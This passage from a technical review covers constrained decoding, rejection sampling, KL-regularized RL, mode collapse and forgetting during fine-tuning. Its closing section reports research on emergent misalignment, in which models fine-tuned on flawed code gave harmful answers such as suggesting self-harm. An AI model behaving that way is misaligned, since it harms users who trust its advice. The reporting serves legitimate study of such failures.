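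Forced tokens also affect the text that follows, because the model conditions on them. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed only one field name in a required JSON format, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. Exact conditioning would not remove this effect, because the rule itself requires the field name.

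### Rules for which $h$ can be computed

Some rules need little or no calculation. If every response must begin with a fixed sentence, the software inserts that sentence and the model continues from there. The result is an exact sample from the filtered model. If only a few outputs are allowed, such as four possible verdicts, the software can compute the probability of each under $\pi_0$, normalize the probabilities and draw one output. Nie and colleagues did the equivalent for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, which reduced the distance from the filtered model to numerical zero.

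Longer outputs are manageable when both the rule and the model have bounded memory. A finite automaton is a checker with a fixed number of internal states, such as one that records only whether the word "code" has appeared. If the model also used only the previous two words, $h$ would depend on those two words, the checker's state and the number of tokens left. A computer could tabulate its values by working backwards from the end, since each value is the average of the values one token later.

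A neural language model conditions on the whole text so far, so no table of manageable size can cover every case. In 2023, Honghua Zhang, Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model, which has bounded memory, to imitate the language model. Their method computes $h$ for the hidden Markov model and uses it to correct the language model's token probabilities. The output always satisfies the rule, but the accuracy of its proportions depends on how closely the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. The same hidden Markov model works for many rules about words without retraining. Kim and colleagues note that the approach is hard to extend to rules that are not about particular words, such as a rule that a story must end happily.

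### Why no general method exists

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a simple example of text that is easy to produce as a whole but hard to produce from left to right. Each document is a large number followed by its two prime factors. A program can write one by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes the number first must then factor it, which takes too long for large enough numbers if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume.

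Lin, Jaech and colleagues proved a more general result in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). They considered strings that consist of a logical formula followed by true/false values that satisfy it. Such a string is quick to check, but the probability of the first value after the formula depends on whether any satisfying assignment starts with that value, and deciding this for arbitrary formulas is NP-hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no amount of training lets a model compute these probabilities efficiently, even if the network grows polynomially with the length of the text. They also constructed a distribution whose next-token probabilities are hard even to approximate within a constant factor.

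Kim and colleagues adapted the argument to filtered models. Their Theorem 1 states that, unless P = NP, there is a fast model and a fast checker for which no fast left-to-right model reproduces the filtered distribution. The proof has four steps:

1. Let $\pi_0$ write logic puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution that may be wrong.
2. Let the rule accept a text only if the solution is correct, which a program can check quickly.
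3. The filtered model then writes a puzzle with positive probability only if the puzzle has a solution.
4. If a fast left-to-right model had the same distribution, multiplying its token probabilities over a given puzzle would reveal whether the puzzle is solvable. That would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

Computing $h$ can be hard even for simple rules. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, consider the rule that a text must have exactly $L$ tokens, which a finite automaton can check. They construct a model that writes $m$ random bits, then ends the text at once if the bits satisfy a given formula and otherwise writes one more token first. The probability that the text ends at the earlier point is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^m$, so computing $h$ before the first token counts the assignments, which is at least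 as hard as finding out whether there are any. The difficulty here comes from the model, but Nie and colleagues show that it can also come from the rule, since computing $h$ for an arbitrary context-free grammar is just as hard when the model picks every symbol uniformly at random.

All these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a method that works for every model and every rule, but they do not show that $h$ is hard to estimate for a ban on discount codes. Pachet and Roy suggest that their results fit the tendency of language models to miss a required metre by a syllable, but theorems about specially built models are weak evidence about why ordinary models miscount syllables.

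The theorems also assume a limited amount of computation before each visible token. Lin and colleagues show that a model can avoid this limit by writing hidden text first. In the factoring example, a model with private notes could choose the primes in them and then write the document. But the probability of a visible response then becomes a sum over all the notes that could have led to it, which usually has too many terms to compute.

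Another option is to stop generating text from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a fully masked or random sequence and refine all positions over many steps. In *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) project the token probabilities onto a constraint after each refinement. They report zero violations in tests on toxicity, molecule design and instruction following. Their projection puts the current distribution first in the divergence, whereas an I-projection puts the new distribution first. It also requires only the most probable sequence to satisfy the constraint. The method therefore enforces the constraint without aiming to sample from the filtered model.

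### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

Rejection sampling is the simplest exact method and needs no knowledge of $h$. It draws complete responses from $\pi_0$ until one obeys the rule. The accepted responses follow the filtered distribution exactly. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the expected running time is proportional to $1/s$. The shop's assistant complies 80% of the time, so it needs 1.25 tries on average. At a compliance rate of 1%, it would need 100.

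Since the filtered model's divergence from $\pi_0$ is $-\ln s$, the expected number of tries is $e$ to the power of that divergence. A divergence of ten nats, which is modest for a long response, would take about 22,000 tries on average. The running time also varies a lot. At 1% compliance, one request in twenty needs about 300 tries or more. The user sees nothing until a complete response has passed the check.

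Rejection sampling can also impose a compliance rate, by accepting each noncompliant response with probability $e^{-\lambda}$. To reach 95% compliance, the shop would accept 21% of the replies that contain a code, and would need an average of 1.19 tries per accepted reply.

Best-of-$n$ sampling fixes the cost in advance. It draws $n$ responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. To find its divergence from $\pi_0$, rank the responses by score and let $u$ be the fraction of $\pi_0$'s responses that score lower than a given one. Choosing the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of that response by $n u^{n-1}$. If no two responses have the same score, the average logarithm of this factor is

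$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ties reduce the divergence, so in general the formula is an upper bound. It gives 0.19 nats for $n = 2$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 3.6 for $n = 100$. Because the bound grows slowly, best-of-$n$ needs a very large number of samples to move far from $\pi_0$.

With a yes/no score and random choice among ties, best-of-$n$ is an exact information projection. It returns a compliant response unless all $n$ draws fail, so a starting compliance rate of $s$ becomes $1-(1-s)^n$. The relative probabilities of responses within the compliant and noncompliant groups don't change. Two draws raise the shop's assistant from 80% to 96% compliance, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the original distribution. But if the starting rate is 1%, 100 draws raise it to only 63%. With a graded score, best-of-$n$ is usually not an exponential tilt, because the factor that reweights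 each response depends on the response's rank and not on its score.

### Estimating $h$ while writing

An estimate of $h$ lets the software avoid bad openings instead of generating whole responses only to reject them. Nie and colleagues compared several estimates on the bracket task, using a toy model for which they could compute the right answer.

| Estimate of $h$ | Distance from the filtered model | Extra model runs per token |
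|---|---|---|
| None (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One token ahead, reusing current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One token ahead, with fresh probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Four trial completions per candidate | 0.047 | 43 |
| Eight trial completions per candidate | 0.018 | 86 |
| Exact | 0.014 | none (computed in advance) |

The small distance in the last row is sampling noise. Trial completions work well but are far too slow for everyday use. Looking one token ahead adds almost no time, but it made the distribution worse on three JSON formats, where a single early choice determined most of what could follow.

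Estimates need to be more accurate when compliance is rare. Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth and $h$ averages $\bar h$ over the permitted tokens, the distance between the estimated and exact next-token distributions is at most $\delta/(\bar h - \delta)$. With $\bar h = 0.5$ and an error of 0.005, the distance is at most about 0.01. With $\bar h = 0.01$, the same error gives an uninformative bound of 1.

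Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict $h$. Software that masks by grammar already tracks which structures are open and which partial words have appeared. Their method, SHIM, takes this information and a candidate token as inputs. For training, they draw 1,000 unconstrained responses from the language model and label every token with whether its response was valid. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the predicted $h$ to the score of each permitted token, so the mask still prevents violations.

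On grammars for logical expressions and database queries, the two versions of SHIM that used all the inputs diverged from the filtered model between a fifth and a quarter as much as masking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long to run. ASAp, which improves its estimates by sampling repeatedly for each request, was up to 20 times slower than masking and ended further from the target. However, SHIM needs some valid responses in its training data. If the model complied once in 1,000 attempts, the training set would contain about one positive example. A rule about meaning would also need a source of information other than a parser, since no parser tracks whether a reply is heading towards a discount code.

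Sequential Monte Carlo combines masking with competition between drafts. It works as follows:

1. Start $N$ drafts of the response in parallel.
2. Extend each draft by a token or a few tokens, using the mask.
3. Give each draft a weight equal to the share of probability that the mask left in place.
4. Draw $N$ drafts from the current set in proportion to their weights, so that some are copied and others dropped, and return to step 2 until the drafts are finished.

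The weights undo the distortion from masking. In the two-opening example, half the drafts start with "Sure" and half with "Sorry", but at the second token the mask leaves 10% of the probability for the "Sure" drafts and 90% for the "Sorry" drafts. With many drafts, redrawing them by weight restores the exact split of 90% "Sorry" and 10% "Sure". With few drafts the result is biased, because sometimes every draft starts with "Sure" and there is no "Sorry" draft to copy. "Sorry" would open 70% of responses with two drafts and 88% with ten. The method takes roughly $N$ times as much computation as ordinary generation, and in long responses many of the surviving drafts are copies with the same beginning. An estimate of $h$ can supply better weights, so that redrawing drops poor drafts before the mask removes most of their probability.

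### GUARD: train first, then reject

GUARD, Kim and colleagues' method, makes rejection sampling practical by first training a network $\pi_\theta$ to imitate the filtered model $p^*$. It then samples from $\pi_\theta$ until a response passes the check. Every output obeys the rule as the checker defines it, and the expected number of tries is $1/a$, where $a$ is the trained network's compliance rate.

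The accepted responses follow $\pi_\theta$ conditioned on the rule, a distribution that we can call $g$. Training is imperfect, so $g$ differs somewhat from $p^*$. But $g$ is the information projection of $\pi_\theta$ onto the compliant policies, and $p^*$ is one of those policies, so the Pythagorean identity gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,g) + \ln\frac{1}{a}$$

The left side is the forward divergence that training minimizes. The first term on the right is the distortion that remains in the output, and the second is the logarithm of the expected number of tries. Neither term can be negative, so reducing the training loss lowers an upper bound on each.

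Suppose the shop trains a network that gives response A 60% of the time, B 30% and a code 10%. The filtered model gives A 62.5% and B 37.5%. The forward divergence is 0.109 nats, of which 0.105 comes from having to reject codes and 0.004 is distortion. With rejection, the network needs an average of 1.11 tries per response, and the shop's customers get A 67% of the time and B 33%.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two rules that the starting models rarely obeyed. In the first, Gemma-2B wrote 30-token texts that had to contain the string "amazing". In the second, a version of GPT-2 continued stories with gloomy openings, and a classifier had to rate the last sentence as highly positive.

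| Rule | Compliance of the starting model | Compliance after training | Average tries before | Average tries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.0023 | 0.416 | 435 | 2.4 |
| Positive ending | 0.005 | 0.306 | 200 | 3.3 |

The networks were trained with distributional policy gradient, and the first training samples were generated with a prompt that asked for the required feature. Without the prompt, almost none of the early samples would have had the feature, and training would have started slowly. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples from the starting model did worse for the same number of samples drawn, because few of them passed the filter.

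Prompting alone also raised compliance, but with much more distortion. A model prompted to write "amazing" tended to use the word near the beginning of a text, whereas under the filtered model it could appear almost anywhere. The prompted texts also repeated one another more. On a measure of shared five-word sequences, the filtered model scored 0.032, GUARD 0.040 and prompting with rejection 0.156.

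Training also uses samples. For the "amazing" rule, Kim and colleagues compared the methods at a budget of 800,000 training samples. GUARD saves about 432 samples per text, so counting samples alone, the savings match the training budget after about 1,850 texts. A service handling thousands of requests a day under one fixed rule would reach that point quickly. But each new rule needs a new round of training, while rejection from $\pi_0$ can start once someone has written the checker.

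## How training toward the projection goes wrong when the model cannot reach it

Even after training, the GUARD networks broke their rules in more than half of their responses, although the filtered models they imitated never do. A fast left-to-right network provably cannot reproduce some filtered models, so training can only produce an approximation. The direction of the divergence that training minimizes largely determines which approximation results.

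### What each direction rewards and punishes

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives them 33%, 34% and 33% of the time. A checker rejects the second answer, so the filtered model splits its probability evenly between the first and the third. Suppose a network could represent only the three policies below. The last column gives each policy's reverse divergence to the tilted target that RL aims at when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and $\beta = 0.1$.

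| Policy | Valid answers | Forward KL, from the filtered model | Reverse KL, to the tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% (starting model) | 66% | 0.42 | 2.98 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 90% | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| 1%, 10%, 89% | 90% | 1.67 | 1.31 |

Forward fitting would leave the model unchanged, with a third of its answers invalid. Reverse fitting would choose the second policy. It would also rank the third policy far above the starting model, even though the third policy almost never gives one of the valid answers.

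The forward divergence averages $\ln(p^*/\pi_\theta)$ over the target's answers, so it becomes large when the network rarely gives an answer that the target gives often. Invalid answers increase it only by taking probability from valid ones. A network that gives invalid answers half the time, but gives valid answers in the same proportions as the target, has a forward divergence of just $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

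The reverse divergence averages over the network's own answers. It penalizes answers that the target rarely produces, but only mildly penalizes the network for leaving out answers that the target does produce, as with the assistant that stopped granting refunds.

### Why a small penalty favours a few answers

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues showed that RL with a KL penalty is reverse fitting toward a tilted distribution, and contrasted it with forward fitting toward a target that the developer writes down. Dymetman builds on this in the paper on binary rewards to explain why RL with a yes/no reward often makes models more accurate but less varied.

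If the reward is 1 for a valid response and 0 otherwise, every policy that gives only valid responses earns an average reward of 1. Maximizing reward alone therefore gives no reason to choose between the filtered model and a policy that always gives the same valid response.

A KL penalty breaks the tie by making the tilted policy the ideal one, and this policy converges to the filtered model as $\beta$ approaches zero. For the shop's assistant, which starts at 80% compliance, the tilted policy at $\beta = 0.1$ breaks the rule about once in 88,000 responses. Dymetman proves convergence in total variation distance and forward divergence.

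The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|p^*)$, is by contrast infinite for every standard network, because such networks give some probability to responses that the filtered model rules out. This is true even of a network that breaks the rule once in a billion responses. A developer therefore can't use the reverse divergence to rank networks, and has to train toward a tilted target with a small $\beta$ instead.

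A small $\beta$ causes problems for an imperfect network because it makes compliance count for much more than diversity. Suppose one version of the shop's assistant always gives response A, so it complies fully, and its divergence from $\pi_0$ is 0.693 nats. Another version complies 99% of the time and keeps A and B at their original odds, with a divergence of 0.181 nats. The first version gets 0.01 more reward and an extra penalty of $0.512\beta$, so once $\beta$ falls below about 0.02, the assistant with only one reply scores higher on the objective.

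The filtered model beats both, so the comparison would be harmless if the network could reach it. Memorizing one valid response is easier than matching the filtered model, because the network only has to learn the next token at each point along a single path, not the right probabilities at every branch. Dymetman concludes that small values of $\beta$ push a network toward a few memorized responses, but calls this a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

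### The 27-sequence experiment

Dymetman tested the prediction on a problem small enough to compute everything exactly. The sequences have three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 possibilities. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. The starting model has random, slightly uneven probabilities and produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time.

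The trained network is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It can't condition the third token on the first, so it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman trained it by gradient ascent on reward minus the KL penalty, for a range of values of $\beta$.

| $1/\beta$ | Entropy in nats | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
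| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As $\beta$ fell, compliance rose to nearly 100%, and entropy fell from about 3.1 nats near the starting model to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. The total variation distance from the filtered model first shrank, as the network put less probability on invalid sequences, and then grew to about 0.67. The best bigram network Dymetman found by minimizing this distance directly was 0.37 away. The forward divergence rose to 6.3 nats, compared with 1.0 for the network that minimized it. The pattern held for eight random starting models.

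The alternatives also have a serious defect. The network with the smallest forward divergence complied only 39% of the time, barely more than the starting model. By that measure it imitates the filtered model most closely, but it would be useless for imposing a rule unless something rejected its invalid output.

Misspecification also explains only part of the collapse. A bigram network can comply fully only if the middle token determines the first, so it can produce at most one valid sequence for each middle token, or three in all. It could write 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions. These sequences hold about 51% of the filtered model's probability, so this policy would be about 0.49 from the target. Its divergence from the starting model would be about 1.7 nats, compared with 2.2 for always writing 000. The training objective therefore scores three sequences higher than one at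 every $\beta$, and the final step down to a single sequence happens because training fails to find the best available policy.

Dymetman found a related failure in a network that could look back two tokens and so could represent the filtered model exactly. With a small $\beta$, training from the starting model still collapsed. Training first with a moderate $\beta$ and continuing from there reduced the problem substantially. This precaution takes little extra work, though a test on 27 sequences is weak evidence about how well it works for language models.

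The experiment is also harsher in one respect than ordinary fine-tuning, where the network begins as an exact copy of $\pi_0$. Here the starting model looks back two tokens, so the bigram network couldn't match even that model.

### Collapse without misspecification

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can collapse when every policy is within reach. They analyse a model with a separate adjustable score for each possible outcome. If gradient ascent maximizes average reward, the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change according to

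$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward for outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Two valid responses have the same $a$, but the more common one has a larger $p$, so it grows faster. That makes it more common still.

If the shop's assistant receives a reward of 1 for compliance and its four responses are treated as separate outcomes, the equation moves the odds of A to B from 5 to 3 to about 6 to 1 by the time compliance reaches 99%. (If C and D counted as a single outcome, the odds would reach about 3.8 to 1.) The filtered model would keep the odds at 5 to 3. The drift slows as violations disappear, because $a$ approaches zero.

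Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse is inevitable under this objective and that regularization only opposes it, but this is too strong if the regularization is an exact KL penalty. With that penalty, the tilted policy is the only point in their model where the gradient is zero and every outcome has positive probability. However, the pull back toward it is weak when $\beta$ is small, especially for responses that have already become rare.

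Their remedy divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current batch. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, a standard RL method ended up in one region, while the corrected version covered them all. The corrected method tries to make probabilities proportional to reward, so it would give A and B equal shares of the assistant's replies. This prevents collapse but discards the starting model's relative probabilities, which an information projection is meant to keep.

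In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) give a proof that seems to rule out collapse. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to detect them. They prove that if the reference model gives every possible output some probability, the optimum under a KL penalty does too, and conclude that the first model can't collapse onto a few outputs.

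The proof is correct about the ideal optimum, but a positive probability can be negligible. Dymetman's bigram network also gave all 27 sequences some probability, but generated 000 in 99.6% of cases. The proof also does not establish that a restricted network will find the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues take the opposite position in the title of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Under the tilted policy, the odds between two responses are their odds under $\pi_0$ multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. If one good answer scores 0.1 higher than another, then at $\beta = 0.01$ training should multiply the odds in its favour by about 22,000. A graded reward with a small $\beta$ therefore makes near-total concentration optimal, even for a network that can represent any policy.

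With a yes/no reward, $\Delta r$ is zero between valid responses, so the optimum keeps their relative odds from $\pi_0$. The optimum can still lack variety, because if $\pi_0$ writes one valid proof a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimum. But if a model trained on an exact yes/no reward has less variety among valid responses than $\pi_0$ had, the cause must be the network or the training process rather than the objective.

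### Filtered targets for theorem proving

Mathematical proofs are a good test because variety is useful in practice. In the proof language Lean, a program checks each attempt, so a user can sample hundreds of proofs and needs only one to be valid. A hard theorem may require an approach that the model rarely tries.

Kruszewski and colleagues set the filtered model as the target for each theorem and compared ways of fitting a network to it. They used $\alpha$-divergences, a family that runs from the forward divergence at $\alpha = 0$ to the reverse at $\alpha = 1$. If $a$ is the network's compliance rate and $g$ is the network conditioned on valid output, they prove that

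$$D_\alpha(\pi_\theta, p^*) = \frac{1-a^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + a^\alpha D_\alpha(g, p^*)$$

The first term penalizes invalid output and the second penalizes wrong proportions among the valid responses. For a network whose output is valid 90% of the time, the first term is about 0.11 when $\alpha$ is near zero, 0.21 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 at $\alpha = 0.999$. When $\alpha$ is near 1, the first term is so much larger than the second that the method behaves like plain reward maximization.

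Each valid proof receives a reward based on $(p^*/\pi_\theta)^{1-\alpha}$, so the reward is larger for proofs that the network writes too rarely. These ratios vary widely, which makes training noisy. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues reduced this noise for forward fitting with a standard RL technique. The ratio $p^*/\pi_\theta$ averages exactly 1 over the network's own samples, so they subtracted 1 from it. This leaves the average update unchanged, but training then raises the probability of responses that the network underproduces and lowers that of responses it overproduces. Kruszewski and colleagues subtract a similar average and also cap the reward, because training was unstable at low $\alpha$ without a cap.

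The target also depends on the starting model's success rate on each theorem. This rate was estimated from four proofs per theorem during training, and using 128 samples computed in advance instead showed no clear benefit.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter prover, far weaker than current systems, trained on about 10,000 theorems and tested on 200 others. GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization.

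| Method | Valid on a single try | Theorems proved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| RL that rewards success within several tries | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| $\alpha = 0$ (forward) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
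| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.997$ | 72.2% | 83.5% |

The model trained using GRPO without a penalty wrote more valid proofs than the starting model but proved 11 fewer theorems. The starting model had already overtaken it at 16 tries. On one theorem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. Raising $\alpha$ generally increased precision and reduced coverage, as the theory predicts.

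The case for forward fitting over an ordinary KL penalty is weaker. Out of 200 theorems, the best $\alpha$ proved only three more than GRPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Coverage also fluctuated between neighbouring settings, from 84.5% at $\alpha = 0.95$ to 86.0% at 0.96 and 81.5% at 0.97.

All these networks were also far from the target, which always writes valid proofs. At low $\alpha$, more than a third of attempts failed. Lean can discard failed proofs, but a shop that runs no checker after training would send invalid replies to customers. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence could matter more when the goal is to align a model with a policy.

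A stronger KL penalty doesn't always solve the problem. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model until its accuracy on competition problems peaked, then kept training with that version as the reference. Accuracy then declined. Penalties of up to $\beta = 0.1$ only delayed the decline, and $\beta = 1$ stopped it but also stopped progress. Increasing $\beta$ shrank $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0)$ much more than $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)$, which they interpret as the loss of good solutions that the reference model had. However, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)$ also grows when a model stops making the reference model's mistakes, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that good solutions were lost. To fix the decline, they add a correct answer sampled from the reference model to every training group, so that training keeps reinforcing solutions the new model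 might otherwise drop.

### When the code computes a different penalty

All of this assumes that the software minimizes the divergence its developers intended. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that common RL code often doesn't. Let $\rho$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's. One popular estimate of the divergence, K1, is the log-ratio $-\ln\rho$. Another, K3, is $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$, which is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1.

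Both estimates are correct on average, but training uses the gradient of the divergence, and a correct estimate can have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of each sampled token and which tokens the model samples. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient includes only the first effect, whereas subtracting the estimate from the reward includes only the second. For K1 the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the right gradient.

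| Estimate and placement | Average effect on training | Observed training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended reverse penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse penalty minus a token-level forward penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Token-level forward penalty | Stable |

The third row follows algebraically from the bias that Shah and colleagues identify. The extra term has the opposite sign to a forward penalty, so training rewards the model for moving away from tokens that the reference model uses. This probably contributed to the collapse, along with the noise in the estimate.

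GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. A developer who does this believes the penalty is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0)$, but the gradient at each token is that of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)$. The ideal policy is then no longer an exponential tilt. If the shop's assistant picked a whole reply as a single token, with a reward of 1 for compliance and $\beta = 0.1$, the forward penalty would leave violations at 1.9%, while the reverse penalty would reduce them to about 0.001%. The odds of A to B would stay at 5 to 3 either way.

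The exact formulas for multipliers and compliance rates therefore apply to code that uses K1 in the reward, but can be very inaccurate for code that uses K3 in the loss. Experiments described as tests of reverse KL regularization may also have tested something closer to forward KL regularization.

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable versions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. At $\beta = 0.05$, K1 in the reward gave Qwen average scores that were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. K1 in the reward also did better when training used samples from slightly outdated versions of the model, as large runs often do to save time, although none of the four gradients is exactly right in that setting.

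## Experiments on keeping safe behaviour during fine-tuning

A projection needs a stated constraint, but developers can't list every behaviour they want a model to keep. Many therefore penalize divergence from the reference model during fine-tuning, hoping to preserve the behaviours they aren't training. They usually apply the penalty only on the training prompts, but most of the behaviour worth keeping appears on other prompts, so they can't tell from theory alone whether this works.

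### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much models forget when they learn a new task. They trained the small language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot controller to pick up a can. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. For each task, they compared many SFT and RL runs with different settings. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

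RL improved performance on the new task and left the old abilities almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores only by degrading old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in larger models of up to 14 billion parameters.

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that they could run hundreds of times. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit with the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task and clothing recognition together. It then trained on digits alone, and its accuracy on clothing fell.

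In the toy task, the network's divergence from its original version, measured only on digits, predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for) of 0.96. SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. The size of the change in the network's weights was a much worse predictor, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the $R^2$ for divergence was 0.71.

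The divergence in these figures is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, with the original model first. An information projection minimizes the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, which did almost as well in the toy task, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The direction matters more for safety than for forgetting, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is fairly insensitive to new behaviour. If harmful answers rise from 0.1% to 25% of responses, and relative probabilities stay the same among the harmful answers and among the rest, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is 0.28 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is 1.17 nats.

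In the toy task, SFT achieved the best trade-off when Shenfeld and colleagues drew each image's training labels from the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's. This preserved more accuracy on clothing than RL did. Their formula for the target minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|q)$, which is infinite for any $q$ that is always correct, because the original network sometimes gives wrong labels. They presumably intended the filtered model, which minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0)$ instead.

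Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each of the five correct labels 18% of the time and each wrong label 2% of the time. The filtered model gives each correct label 20% of the time, and its divergence from the original is 0.11 nats. In one of the ordinary SFT runs, the training data labelled every even digit 0. A model that always answers 0 for this picture is equally correct, but its divergence from the original is 1.71 nats.

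RL moves a model less far from its starting point than ordinary SFT does, because RL trains on the model's own responses. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on chemistry. The two that trained on the model's own responses kept it close to the original model, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers, while the two that trained on other models' responses moved it much further.

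They also prove that RL with a yes/no reward converges to the closest fully correct policy. The proof treats each round of RL as a projection followed by a fit. It assumes that the policies form an exponential family and that the fits are nearly exact. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the first condition. Nearly exact fits are doubtful too, because ordinary RL takes one small step at a time and drifts towards responses that are already common. At 99% compliance, this drift leaves the shop's assistant 0.31 nats from $\pi_0$, when 0.18 would have been enough. RL therefore tends to stay close to $\pi_0$ without computing the projection, which is consistent with SFT on the projected labels doing better.

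### Weaker results elsewhere

Other experiments found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured the divergence in the same direction and found a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, although each correlation rests on only six data points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RL learned the new task more slowly than SFT but left more of the model's internal circuits intact. The paper suggests that this may explain some of the forgetting that output divergence does not.

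One reason for the mixed results is that everyone measured the divergence on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound that uses the old task instead:

$$\text{change in average reward} \le B\sqrt{\frac{H\,\bar D}{2}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and responses have 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Divergence on the new task doesn't appear in the bound, so a penalty on the new task can protect the old one only if the two kinds of data are similar enough.

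### When narrow training spreads bad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws. The models, most clearly GPT-4o, then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a severe test for any method that relies on staying close to $\pi_0$, because the training data contain no examples of the behaviour the developer most wants to prevent.

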